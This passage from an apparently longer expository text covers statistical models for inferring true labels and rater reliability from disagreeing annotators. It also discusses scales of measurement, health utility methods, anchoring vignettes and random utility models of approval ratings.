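The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Dawid and Skene call this a "slow but sure" way to find the error rates that best fit the labels. It can still settle on a solution that reverses the right answers, so that every rater appears usually wrong.

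As an example of the first step, suppose that the 90% rater calls an answer good and both 60% raters call it bad:

| | If the answer is good | If the answer is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 90% rater says good | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 60% rater says bad | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Other 60% rater says bad | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.144 | 0.036 |

Since good and bad answers are equally common, the probability that this one is good is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 0.8, even though most of the raters said bad. Six 60% raters would all have to say bad to outweigh the 90% rater. In the second step, this answer counts as 0.8 of a good answer and 0.2 of a bad one, so each 60% rater is counted as making 0.8 of a mistake.

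Romney and colleagues did a similar calculation with only four of their students, two strong and two weak. It gave the right answer to 37 of the 40 questions, including all 28 for which the calculated probability was at least 0.99.

For yes/no labels, a rater's confusion matrix is determined by two numbers, which Batchelder and Romney (1988), in *Test theory without an answer key*, call the hit rate and the false alarm rate. These separate severity from reliability. Suppose a severe rater approves 70% of good answers (the hit rate) and 10% of bad ones (the false alarm rate), while a lenient rater approves 90% and 30%. If good and bad answers are equally common, both raters are right 80% of the time, but the severe rater's approval multiplies the odds that an answer is good by 7, and the lenient rater's by only 3. A rejection from the lenient rater multiplies the odds that an answer is bad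 by 7, and one from the severe rater by only 3.

### Difficult items and guessing raters

The Dawid–Skene model treats all items in a category as equally hard. *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (2024) tested this assumption on crowd-sourced labels and on dental data by counting the positive votes for each item. The Dawid–Skene model predicted too many items with an intermediate number of positive votes, and models with item difficulty generally fitted better.

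Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, add difficulty in a model called GLAD:

P(rater i labels item j correctly) = σ(α_i β_j).

Here α_i is the rater's ability and β_j, which is always positive, is the item's easiness. On a very hard item β_j is close to zero and everyone is right about half the time. A rater with a negative α_i can tell the categories apart but reverses the labels, perhaps because they misread the instructions.

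Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 raters labelling 1,000 images, half easy and half hard. All raters were always right on the easy images, while good raters were right on 95% of the hard ones and bad raters on 54%. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, Dawid–Skene 8.4% and the majority vote 11.2%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad raters as 25 to 1, but a majority vote would almost never be wrong with that many good raters. The error rates make sense if there were 25 bad raters for each good one.

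Easy images make bad raters look better than they are. Across all images, a bad rater is right 77% of the time and a good one 97.5%, so Dawid–Skene gives the good rater's vote about three times the weight (in log-odds). On the hard images, where the votes differ, the good rater's vote should have about 18 times the weight.

The gains on real data were smaller. Twenty online workers judged whether the smiles in 160 photos were genuine. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78% of the photos, compared with 72% for the majority vote, a difference of ten photos. Labeling every smile fake would have matched the experts on 64%.

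*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) focuses on people who click through a task for the money. In MACE, rater j gives the correct label with probability θ_j and otherwise guesses according to a personal habit, such as always choosing the first option. When the question is yes/no and the rater guesses by tossing a coin, θ_j is the same quantity that Romney and colleagues call competence. On three language datasets, the correlation with raters' true accuracy was about 0.9 for the estimated θ_j and between 0.13 and 0.80 for Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement. Kappa did worst where nearly everyone gave the same correct answers, because its formula counted most of their agreement as chance.

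A rater's share of correct labels doesn't show whether they are guessing. If 90% of answers are good, someone who labels every answer good without reading it is right 90% of the time. A confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each label for good and bad answers, exposes this rater because the probabilities are the same for both. Each of the rater's labels therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is good by 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

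### Reliability on ordered scales

*Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes that a confusion matrix that treats K ordered marks as separate categories needs K(K − 1) numbers per rater, or 20 for a five-point scale. Such a matrix also ignores that a 4 is a smaller mistake than a 1 when the right mark is 5.

The *signal detection model* uses the order. If the item's true category is m, then

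P(rater j gives at least k) = σ(d_j m − c_jk).

The number d_j measures reliability, because it describes how sharply the rater distinguishes neighbouring categories. The thresholds c_jk describe how severe the rater is and whether their marks crowd towards the middle. On a scale of five marks, each rater has four thresholds and one d_j, which makes five numbers to estimate.

The *hierarchical rater model* needs only two. It assumes that each essay has an ideal mark m, and makes the probability that rater j gives a mark of k proportional to

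exp(−(k − m − b_j)² / (2s_j²)).

Here b_j is the rater's bias, which is negative for a severe rater, and s_j is the spread of the rater's marks. If an essay's ideal mark is 3, a rater with a bias of −0.5 and a spread of 0.5 will nearly always give it a 2 or a 3, each with a probability of 49%. A rater with the same bias but a spread of 1 will give marks 1 to 5 with probabilities of 13%, 36%, 36%, 13% and 2%. The second rater is as severe as the first but much less reliable.

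A further level of the model links the ideal marks to the candidate's ability. If ten examiners mark the same essay, they establish what the essay deserves, but the candidate may have written it on a bad day. The many-facet Rasch model can treat the ten marks as independent evidence of the candidate's ability, and so can exaggerate how much they show about it.

### Which models work best

*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) fitted six models to four language datasets and compared the inferred labels with experts' labels. The choice of model made almost no difference to accuracy on two of the datasets, but it did matter for judgements of whether one sentence follows from another and for Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players mark what phrases in a text refer to.

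| Share of labels correct | Sentence task | Phrase Detectives |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90% | 88% |
| Same error rates for all raters | 89% | 87% |
| Item difficulty only | 89% | – |
| Dawid–Skene | 92% | 94% |
| Dawid–Skene with partial pooling | 93% | 89% |
| MACE | 93% | 93% |
| Rater ability and item difficulty | 93% | – |

Modeling differences between raters improved the results, but modeling item difficulty alone did not. The Phrase Detectives data were too sparse to estimate item difficulty.

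Partial pooling generally improved predictions of held-out labels on the three smaller datasets, but it lowered accuracy by five percentage points on Phrase Detectives. Paun and colleagues attribute this drop to the mix of players. A handful were skilled and prolific and the rest were much weaker, so pooling pulled the estimates for both groups towards an average that fit neither.

The typical player who had confessed to spamming was right 55% of the time, because calling nearly every phrase a new topic is often correct. An honest player in the dataset could easily score lower than a lucky spammer.

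### Carelessness and minority taste

All these models assume that each item has one right answer, which is reasonable for a quiz or a diagnosis but much less so for judging whether a joke is funny or a chatbot's answer is too long.

Suppose the raters on a panel are all equally careful, and each one's labels match their own taste 90% of the time. Some like brief answers and others like thorough ones. Half of all answers suit each taste, and the two tastes agree on 60% of answers, so their correlation is 0.2. Each rater's labels have a correlation of 0.8 with their own taste. The correlation between two raters' labels is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if they share a taste and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 if they don't.

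If two raters prefer brevity and one prefers thoroughness, the three-rater formula estimates an accuracy of 90% for the first two and 58% for the third. If two prefer thoroughness and one prefers brevity, the rater who prefers brevity gets the 58%, even though no one has become more or less careful. This happens because the model treats the more common taste as correct and departures from it as mistakes.

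A careless rater could also score 58%. Dropping that rater loses very little information, but dropping a rater with different preferences hides what a whole group of users wants. A confusion matrix doesn't help tell the two apart, because it records which categories a rater mixes up, not which items the rater sees differently.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, studied this with two datasets in which other quality checks had already identified the spammers. In one, 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 crowd workers answered questions about their own working lives. The researchers removed the raters who scored worst on MACE, average kappa, or a third measure, CrowdTruth, and compared the remaining answers with those of all the genuine raters.

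Every method moved the average answer further from the true one once it had removed more than about 5% of raters. On the workers' survey, no method classified people more accurately than keeping everyone, so at least half of the people removed at every cut-off were genuine. Most spammers looked like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer instead of answering at random. The 5% figure is a rough guide because it comes from only two datasets, but filtering by agreement is clearly risky when people are giving opinions.

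### Shared mistakes

Agreement can also make biased raters look accurate. Suppose three raters are each right 70% of the time, but raters b and c both favor confident-sounding answers and so make many of the same mistakes. Rater a has a correlation of 0.16 with each of them, and their correlation with each other is 0.64. The three-rater formula then estimates that b and c are right 90% of the time and a is right 60% of the time.

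If b and c call an answer good and a calls it bad, the model gives a 98% probability that the answer is good. The correct probability is about 55%, because b and c are wrong together on 21% of answers. With three raters, the model's fit doesn't reveal this error, because three accuracies can always match the three correlations when the signs allow it and no accuracy has to exceed 100%.

Most of the students who took the quiz thought that someone called Burton starred in *Spartacus*, and the model gave this wrong answer a high probability. GLAD would not have solved this either. In GLAD, a hard question can lower competent raters' accuracy to 50% but never below it, so GLAD cannot represent a question that misleads most people.

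Language models that judge other models' answers may be especially prone to shared mistakes because they learn from overlapping data. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026), the majority of a panel of 17 such judges was wrong on 23% of items from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with known answers. Seventeen independent judges, each right 70% of the time, would have a wrong majority on only 4%. Even on the half of the items with the lowest uncertainty under a Dawid–Skene model, the panel was wrong on 9%. These errors could come from similar training or from misleading questions, and either would violate the assumption of independence.

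To find a mistake that everyone shares, we need evidence from outside the panel. Whitehill and colleagues allow for such evidence by setting the labels of any items whose true answers are known to those answers, which also improves the estimates of the raters' reliability.

### Testing for a single answer key

Romney and colleagues' approach, called cultural consensus theory, includes a check on whether the raters share one set of answers. If they do, and their mistakes are independent, the chance-corrected agreement between any two raters is the product of their competences. One competence value per rater then explains the whole table of agreements, apart from sampling error.

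*Factor analysis* finds such columns and measures how much of the table each one explains. Romney and colleagues require the first factor to have only positive entries and to be several times as large as the second. For the students' quiz, the first two factors had sizes of 13.95 and 2.71.

Romney and colleagues also applied the test in Guatemala, where informants had classified 27 diseases. The first factor explained 69% of the variance in answers about whether a disease is contagious, and the second explained 8%. For answers about whether a disease needs a hot or a cold remedy, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative entries on the first factor. The other 12 did not share an answer key either. They concluded that these informants did not share a set of beliefs about hot and cold remedies, so it made no sense to estimate who knew the right answers.

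The test is worse at detecting small minorities. In the example with two tastes, a panel of six raters who love brevity and four who love thoroughness would have factors of about 4.1 and 2.3, and would clearly fail the test. With nine and two, the factors would be 5.8 and 1.2. Their ratio of nearly five is close to the one Romney and colleagues accepted for the quiz, so the two dissenters would probably be judged incompetent. A panel with only one dissenter would fit the single-key model perfectly.

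Passing the test shows that people share an answer, which may be all an anthropologist needs. The Guatemalan informants' agreement about contagion shows what they believe, but those beliefs could still be medically wrong.

Differences in estimated competence can also be due to luck. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* (2013) reports that the model's estimates can differ between people, sometimes substantially, even when everyone is equally competent. The paper provides a statistical test for this, which is worth running before firing anyone over a low score.

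### What repeated ratings add

Asking a rater to label the same items twice can distinguish carelessness from taste, even when no other rater shares that taste. If the two rounds are independent and a rater's labels follow their own view with probability q, the correlation between the rounds is (2q − 1)². The rater who prefers thoroughness has a correlation of 0.64, so their q is 90%, while a careless rater with an accuracy of 58% has a correlation of about 0.03.

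We can then work out how much the dissenter's taste differs from the majority's. The model's 58% corresponds to a correlation of 0.16 with the majority's key. Dividing this by 0.8, the value of 2q − 1 from the repeated ratings, gives 0.2, so the two tastes agree on 60% of answers. For the careless rater, the same division gives 1, so that rater has the majority's taste but reports it badly.

The anthropologist James Boster twice asked Aguaruna informants in Peru to name the manioc plants in a garden. Romney and colleagues recount that the informants who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers across the two tests. This supports Boster's view that the informants who agreed with the group knew more about manioc. If the dissenters had simply used a different system of names, they should have been as consistent as everyone else.

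When people rate the same items twice, those who remember their first answers will look more reliable than they are. A spammer who always clicks "bad" is also perfectly consistent, so we need to check whether the labels vary with the items as well as whether they agree between rounds. Repeating the ratings may not reveal the errors of the raters who fell for confident-sounding answers, because they would probably fall for them again.

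## Giving a rating scale a fixed zero and unit

In the example with two chatbot answers, the better answer had a utility of 0.5 only because we set the average threshold of its two raters to zero. If a third rater with a threshold of 3 joins the panel, the average rises to 1, and resetting the zero to that average changes the answer's utility to −0.5. The gap between the two answers is still 1, but we can't tell from either utility whether the better answer is good. An *anchor* is a fixed outcome, price or example that sets a scale's zero or unit independently of who is on the panel.

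### What the numbers on a scale can mean

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to report on whether anyone can measure human sensations. Its members debated for seven years and still disagreed, mainly about what counts as measurement. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) proposed classifying scales by how much we can change their numbers and still use them for their purpose.

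| Scale | What we may do to every number | Example | Statement it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Anything that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | "Better" |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant and add a constant | Temperature in Celsius | "A bigger improvement" |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | Length of time | "Twice as good" |

Suppose three essays have marks of 2, 3 and 5 on an ordinal scale. Marks of 2, 10 and 11 would keep the same order, but the larger gap would then be between the first two essays instead of the last two. We can therefore say that the third essay is the best, but not that the gap between the second and third is larger than the gap between the first and second.

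On an interval scale, equal steps stay equal when you convert the units. The steps from 10°C to 20°C and from 20°C to 30°C are both 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. But 20°C isn't twice as warm as 10°C, because they are 68°F and 50°F. Twenty minutes, however, is twice as long as ten minutes in any unit.

The utilities in the Bradley–Terry model form an interval scale if we trust the logistic curve. Adding 3 to all of them changes no prediction, so utilities of 1 and 2 could just as well be 4 and 5, and "twice as good" has no meaning. Star ratings without such a model are only ordinal. Stevens conceded that psychologists often get useful results by averaging ordinal numbers, but warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between the numbers are unequal.

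"Twice" makes sense on an interval scale if we say where we are measuring from. A rise from 10°C to 30°C is twice as large as a rise from 10°C to 20°C, and this is also true in Fahrenheit. If death has a utility of 0, a condition with a utility of 0.8 is twice as far above death as one with a utility of 0.4.

### Dead = 0 and full health = 1

Health economists use this scale to compare treatments for very different conditions by multiplying the years a patient spends in a condition by its utility. Curing a condition that has a utility of 0.7 and would have lasted ten years gains the equivalent of 10 × (1 − 0.7) = 3 years of full health.

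In the *standard gamble*, a patient chooses between living ten years with asthma and taking a treatment that gives ten years of full health with probability p and otherwise kills immediately. The interviewer varies p until the patient has no preference. If people judge a gamble by its average utility, the utility of asthma is then

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

The *time trade-off* involves no risk. The patient chooses between ten years with asthma and a shorter life in full health. If the patient considers seven healthy years as good as ten years with asthma, asthma has a utility of 7/10, or 0.7. For *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, a British study of a skin disease, interviewers in 2022 varied the number of healthy years until the participant was indifferent. The method can be coarse. In *Health utilities and willingness to pay in adult patients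 with coeliac disease*, the smallest amount of time patients could give up was six months out of ten years, so the utilities moved in steps of 0.05.

The third method, the *visual analogue scale*, is an unpaired rating. The patient marks a point on a line, which in the coeliac study ran from 0 for the worst health the patient could imagine to 100 for the best. These ends differ from death and full health, since some people can imagine health worse than death. Suppose a patient puts death at 20, asthma at 60 and full health at 100. On a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health, asthma is then (60 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 0.5, rather than the 0.6 obtained by dividing its raw rating by 100.

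### Why the three methods disagree

The three methods generally give different values, so they can't all be measuring the same utility without error. Patients in *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, a study of two operations for cancer of the gullet, valued their own health and seven possible outcomes of treatment. The visual analogue scale gave lower values than the standard gamble for all of them. Bleichrodt (2002), in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities*, reports that the standard gamble also usually gives higher values than the time trade-off.

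Such differences affect which treatments look worth their cost. If asthma is valued at 0.7 by the time trade-off and 0.85 by the standard gamble, a ten-year cure gains three healthy years by the first method and one and a half by the second, so each healthy year costs twice as much by the second. *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble* (Morimoto and Fukui, 2007) reviewed 164 articles from 1966 to 1999 and found that 40% of the measurements used the time trade-off, 31% a rating scale and 29% the standard gamble. The published values for two diseases could therefore differ because they were measured by different methods.

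The traditional explanation for the gap between the two choice methods is time preference. Bleichrodt writes the utility of living T years in a condition as H × G(T), where H is the utility of the condition and G(T) is the value of T years of life. In the standard gamble, both the asthma and the full health last ten years, so G(10) cancels. In the time trade-off, H × G(10) = G(7), so

H = G(7) / G(10).

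G(7)/G(10) equals 0.7 only if every year counts the same. The three years the patient gives up are the last three, and most people care less about distant years. If each year is worth about 3% less than the one before, the ratio is 0.73, so the time trade-off's 0.70 is too low. In *Time preference bias in Time Trade Off*, van der Pol and Roux also found an average adjustment of about 0.03, which is a small part of the gap in the asthma example.

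Another explanation is that people don't judge gambles by their average utility. *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* notes that people have trouble with probabilities and may dislike taking risks. A patient who dislikes gambling with their life will demand a high p even if the asthma is quite bad, and the method records that p as the utility of asthma. Bleichrodt gives two separate reasons why p may be too high. People tend to treat a large probability as if it were smaller, so someone who accepts the gamble at 70% may be treating that chance as 55%, in which case the true utility is 0.55. People also mind losses more than they value gains of the same size. They see living with the condition as their starting point and death as a loss, so they want a better chance of a cure to compensate for the risk of dying.

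Loss aversion raises time trade-off values too, because giving up years is a loss. We could check this by reversing the question and asking how many years with asthma are as good as seven healthy years. The patient would then be losing health and gaining years, and might demand 12 years instead of 10, which would lower the utility to 7/12, or 0.58. People also tend to give extra weight to the unit they answer in, which in the time trade-off is years. This makes them more reluctant to give years up, which also raises the value.

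The time trade-off therefore has errors in both directions, which may roughly cancel, while most of the standard gamble's errors push its values up. Bleichrodt suggests this is why several studies found the time trade-off closer to people's actual preferences, though he calls the conclusion tentative. If he is right, correcting the time trade-off only for time preference could make it less accurate, because that would remove the error that offsets the others.

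Some economists still prefer the standard gamble because expected utility, the theory behind it, is the leading account of how people *should* decide under risk. Bleichrodt replies that an interviewer has to measure the preferences people have, and that biased measurements lead to bad decisions even when the theory that uses them is sound. His argument seems right to me about measurement, but it doesn't show that the time trade-off is safe to use.

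The method also assumes that people give up the same share of their life however long it is, so someone who would trade 10 years with asthma for 7 healthy years would also trade 20 for 14. Van der Pol and Roux found this held in their data, but Attema and Brouwer (2010), in *On the (not so) constant proportional trade-off in TTO*, describe the evidence as mixed.

Patients don't have to sacrifice anything when they rate a condition on the visual analogue scale. A patient can put asthma at 50 without being willing to give up five years of life, or to run a 50% risk of death, to cure it. Some people may also avoid the ends of the line, as some examiners avoid very high and very low marks. This would lower the values of mild conditions but should raise those of very bad ones, so it can't easily explain why the cancer patients' ratings were lower for every outcome, including an inoperable tumour.

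### Anchoring vignettes

Few of the things people rate have ends as clear as death and full health. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, instead used anchoring vignettes, the fictional cases that every respondent rates. Their survey asked how much say people have in getting the government to address issues that interest them, from 1 for "no say at all" to 5 for "unlimited say". Respondents answered for themselves and then for people who all lack clean drinking water. Three of these were:

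- Moses, who can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence.
- Jane, whose opposition party has promised to help but is certain to lose the election.
- Alison, whose opposition candidate has promised to help and looks likely to win.

King and colleagues then turn each respondent's own answer into one of seven places. An answer that matches the rating for Moses, Jane or Alison goes in place 2, 4 or 6. The odd-numbered places are for answers that match none of them: place 1 is below Moses, places 3 and 5 are just below and just above Jane, and place 7 is above Alison. Suppose two respondents both give themselves a 3:

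| | Moses | Jane | Alison | Own answer | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Second respondent | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The first respondent has more say than Jane, and the second has less. The second gave everyone else higher numbers, so a 3 from that respondent indicates less say than a 3 from the first.

These places are only ordinal. King and colleagues also show how two vignettes could provide a zero and a unit. If Moses is 0 and Alison is 1, a respondent's position is

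(own answer − Moses's rating) / (Alison's rating − Moses's rating).

The first respondent is at (3 − 1) / (4 − 1), or 0.67, and the second at (3 − 2) / (5 − 2), or 0.33. This formula requires each person's categories to be evenly spaced, which we can check with Jane's ratings. She is at 0.33 for the first respondent and 0.67 for the second, although her circumstances are the same. Either the categories are unevenly spaced or the two respondents imagine Jane differently. Imagining her differently would invalidate both the formula and the seven places, while uneven spacing would invalidate only the formula, because the seven places depend only on order.

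Respondents sometimes rate two vignettes the same or reverse their expected order, as *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* explains. For example, someone who gives a 3 to Moses, Jane and themselves could be in place 2, 3 or 4.

King and colleagues tried the method on 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico in 2002. The Mexicans, who had recently voted out their ruling party, reported having less say than the Chinese. Recoding the answers reversed this, and 40% of the Chinese respondents placed themselves below Moses. The study had no independent measure of political say to check the result against, but the reversal fits the difference between the two political systems, so the correction probably went in the right direction.

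### Testing the vignettes

The correction depends on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that people use the same standard for themselves and for the vignettes. It would fail if someone out of work exaggerated their own health problems to justify not working, but judged a stranger's problems fairly. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone understands the vignettes alike, apart from random error. It would fail if some respondents thought Alison's influence came from elections and others thought it came from personal connections.

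Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011), in *Slipping Anchor?*, tested both assumptions on older people in England who had rated their mobility and cognition. If everyone understands the vignettes alike, the gap people see between two vignettes shouldn't vary with their own characteristics, so the researchers checked whether it did. To test response consistency, they estimated people's thresholds from the vignettes and again from measurements such as walking speed and memory tests, and compared the two. They rejected both assumptions for both mobility and cognition.

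A weaker test, which compared only the distances between thresholds, did not reject response consistency for cognition. But people who set every threshold one point higher for themselves than for strangers would pass this test, and the vignettes would still give the wrong correction.

Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues (2013), in *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults*, ran similar tests on people aged 50 and over at eight sites in Africa and Asia. Vignette equivalence failed across the sites for mobility and cognition. Tested site by site, the mobility vignettes passed in Ghana, Kenya, South Africa and India. But the three African sites that passed had only 105 to 213 respondents, too few to detect modest differences. Of the five sites with more than 1,000 respondents, only India passed.

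With a large sample, a test can also reject an assumption because of differences too small to matter, and the mobility vignettes had similar estimated positions at all the sites. The positions of the memory vignettes differed more between sites. On a scale from 1 for no difficulty to 5 for extreme difficulty, respondents in Ghana gave the person with the worst memory an average of 4.75 and the person with the next worst 3.49. At the Indian site, the averages were 3.33 and 3.48.

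Response consistency failed at all three sites where Hirve and colleagues could test it. The test assumes that the physical and mental measurements capture every real health difference associated with age, sex or education. If older people have knee pain that a four-metre walk doesn't reveal, the pain will show up in the test as a different use of the scale. Hirve and colleagues concluded that the failures ruled out using the vignettes to compare countries. Bago d'Uva and colleagues allow that vignettes may still move some estimates in the right direction, but this is a weaker claim than saying the corrected answers are comparable.

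Better-written vignettes may still not satisfy both assumptions at once. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* points out that a detailed description helps everyone picture the same patient, but also makes that patient less like the respondent, who may then judge the patient by a different standard from the one they apply to themselves. In *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) replaced text with pictures. This seemed to improve response consistency, but different groups still interpreted the vignettes differently.

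### Comparing utilities between people

Suppose two patients, Maria and John, both judge seven healthy years equal to ten years with asthma. Each gets a utility of 0.7 for life with asthma. If we multiplied all of John's utilities by 10, so that full health was worth 10 and asthma 7, they would still fit the same choices. Health economists set full health at 1 for both patients by convention, and the patients' answers can't show that full health is worth as much to John as to Maria.

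The convention matters when a hospital can afford only one treatment. Suppose one treatment would raise Maria's utility from 0.7 to 1, and another would raise John's from 0.5 to 0.7. Maria would gain 0.3 and John 0.2, so the hospital would treat Maria. If the step from death to full health were worth twice as much to John, his gain would be 0.4 on Maria's scale, and the hospital would treat him instead. One can defend the convention as fair because it gives everyone's healthy life the same weight, but that is an ethical argument, not a result of the measurement.

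Harsanyi's *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* distinguishes comparing differences in utility from comparing levels. Utilitarians need to compare differences because they add up gains and losses. Rawls's maximin principle, which gives priority to whoever is worst off, requires comparing levels. Adding 1 to all of John's utilities would leave his gain from treatment the same but raise his utility level above Maria's, so a comparison of levels also depends on where each person's zero lies.

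There is no agreed solution. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, says there are at least as many views as authors, and quotes Jeremy Bentham, who compared adding up different people's happiness to adding apples to pears. The essay *welfare economics* defends comparing happiness between people with an idea from the economist Francis Edgeworth, who took the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice as the common unit.

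Edgeworth's unit may not be comparable between people, because they may differ in how finely they notice things. If Maria can distinguish 100 steps between misery and bliss and John only 50, her happiness counts for twice as much, even if his is just as intense. The Bradley–Terry model's unit has the same problem when we fit the model to each person separately. The unit is the gap in utility at which the better item wins 73% of the time, so a person who chooses more consistently gets larger utilities without necessarily caring more.

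If the assumptions behind vignettes hold, two people who both place themselves between Jane and Alison have roughly similar amounts of political say, but the vignettes don't show whether one cares about it far more than the other. Money also provides a common unit, but a poor patient who would pay $100 for a cure may want it more than a rich one who would pay $1,000.

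## Approval as a choice against an outside option

A shopper who dislikes everything in a store can leave without buying anything. Economists call this the *outside option* and set its utility to zero, so an item has positive utility if the shopper would rather have it than keep the money. A thumbs-up has the same mathematical form as a purchase. We can therefore analyze ratings with many of the methods that economists and market researchers developed for purchases, though a rater doesn't pay for anything.

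### Random utility theory

The economist Daniel McFadden developed the standard model of these choices in the 1970s. It belongs to *random utility theory*, which Croissant (2020), in *mlogit*, calls the reference approach in economics. In this theory, an option's utility is the sum of a part the analyst can predict and a random part, and people choose the option with the highest utility. In Thurstone's model, the random part is the variation in a judge's impression. For economists, it also includes whatever the analyst didn't measure. A commuter might, for example, take a slow bus instead of a fast train because of a heavy suitcase, and the choice would look random to an analyst who didn't know about the suitcase.

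If the random parts are independent and all follow the same extreme value distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the right, the result is the *logit* model:

P(choose i) = e^(λu_i) / (e^(λu_1) + e^(λu_2) + … + e^(λu_n)).

Here u_i is the predictable part of option i's utility, and λ is the *scale factor*, which gets smaller as the random part gets larger. Suppose λ is 1 and a café offers a sandwich with a utility of 1 and a soup with a utility of 0. Customers then choose the sandwich 58% of the time, the soup 21% of the time and nothing 21% of the time.

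With two items and no outside option, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. With one item, an outside option and a λ of 1, the probability of buying is

e^u / (e^u + e^0) = σ(u).

In the threshold model, rater j approves an item of utility u with probability σ(u − c_j), which is also the probability of choosing the item over an outside option with utility c_j. If we set the outside option's utility to zero for every rater, we measure each rater's utilities from that rater's own threshold. An essay may then have a utility of 1 for a lenient teacher and −1 for a severe one, even though both think equally well of it.

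### Approval without a cost

A rater who clicks "good" gives up nothing, unlike someone who buys a €50 game and has €50 less for everything else. Schramm and Lichters (2024), in *Incentive alignment in anchored MaxDiff yields superior predictive validity*, tested how much this matters. They asked 448 people which of 16 PlayStation 5 games they would buy at given prices. About half knew their answers could have consequences, because one in 40 would receive a game they had chosen, plus whatever was left of €55 in cash. The others answered hypothetically. Everyone then made a few more choices that could have consequences, which the researchers tried to predict from the earlier answers.

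The answers with consequences predicted about 65% of the later choices correctly, compared with 48% for the hypothetical ones. Most of the difference came from false predictions of a purchase, which occurred in 22% of cases with the hypothetical answers and 10% with the others. The predicted order of the games was less affected. When participants ranked six games, the average rank correlation with the predictions was 0.65 or 0.72 with consequences, depending on the question format, and 0.64 without. So the lack of consequences seems to have lowered people's thresholds for saying yes more than it changed which games they preferred. This matters to anyone who uses thumbs-ups to decide whether an answer is good enough.

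Some approvals do have consequences for the rater. A programmer who accepts an edit from Cursor has to work with it afterwards, so accepting it resembles a purchase more than giving a thumbs-up does.

The outside option also depends on what people think they could get elsewhere. *Re-examining the no-choice option in conjoint analysis* (Hung, Kurz et al., 2025) shows that survey respondents who don't know a market may infer its prices from the survey itself. For example, someone may think $150 is a bargain for a pair of headphones after seeing ten pairs at about $200, but refuse to pay it after seeing ten at $80. In the paper's experiments, this learning affected the estimated values of brands but not of other product features. Raters could similarly infer what quality to expect from the answers they see, and approve a mediocre answer after reading five terrible ones. Showing the answers in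 random order keeps this from favoring particular answers, but the shifting approval threshold still adds noise.

### Careless or indifferent

If a person chooses A over B with probability σ(λ(u_A − u_B)), their choices reveal only the product of the scale factor λ and the utility gap u_A − u_B. Someone who chooses A 62% of the time could have a utility gap of 1 and a scale factor of 0.5, or a gap of 0.5 and a scale factor of 1. We therefore can't tell from the choices alone whether they clearly prefer A but choose carelessly, or choose carefully but only slightly prefer A.

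Choices between other items help only a little, because doubling a person's noise on every choice has the same effect on their choice probabilities as halving all their preference gaps. Suppose both people also prefer B to C by 3. The careful person chooses B 95% of the time and the careless one 82% of the time. But a careful person with a gap of only 1.5 would also choose B 82% of the time.

The models that estimate raters' reliability avoid this problem by assuming that all raters share the same latent utilities. Under that assumption, a rater whose log-odds are half as large as everyone else's must be less reliable. Without it, the same labels could come from a careful rater with milder opinions.

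Asking the same question twice lets us distinguish carelessness from unusual taste, but not from indifference. If each person chooses A with 62% probability each time, only 53% give the same answer twice (0.62² + 0.38²), and we can't tell whether the people who switched were careless or nearly indifferent.

In 1993, Swait and Louviere proposed a test of whether two sources of data reflect the same preferences, such as the routes people choose in a survey and the routes they actually take. If only the noise differs, all the estimates from one source are the same multiple of those from the other. Suppose that in the survey an extra minute of travel lowers utility by 0.04 and an extra dollar lowers it by 0.06. If the estimates from real trips are 0.02 and 0.03, the preferences are the same but the scale factor is half as large. If they are 0.02 and 0.06, people care less about time, relative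 to money, than they did in the survey. The analyst fits both sources with the same preferences, letting the ratio of their scale factors vary, then checks whether separate preferences would fit significantly better.

This method gives only the ratio of the scale factors, but that is often sufficient. If a rater's log-odds for 20 answers are all half as large on Friday as they were on Monday, the rater is probably tired, because a change of mind would be unlikely to shrink all 20 by the same proportion.

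### Willingness to pay

The scale factor cancels when we divide one utility by another. The best-known such ratio is *willingness to pay*, the most a person would pay for something. Suppose a game has a utility of 2 when it is free, and each euro of its price subtracts 0.05. The buyer is indifferent between the game and the outside option at a price of 2/0.05, or €40. If the buyer's choices were twice as noisy, we would estimate 1 and 0.025 instead, and the ratio would still be €40.

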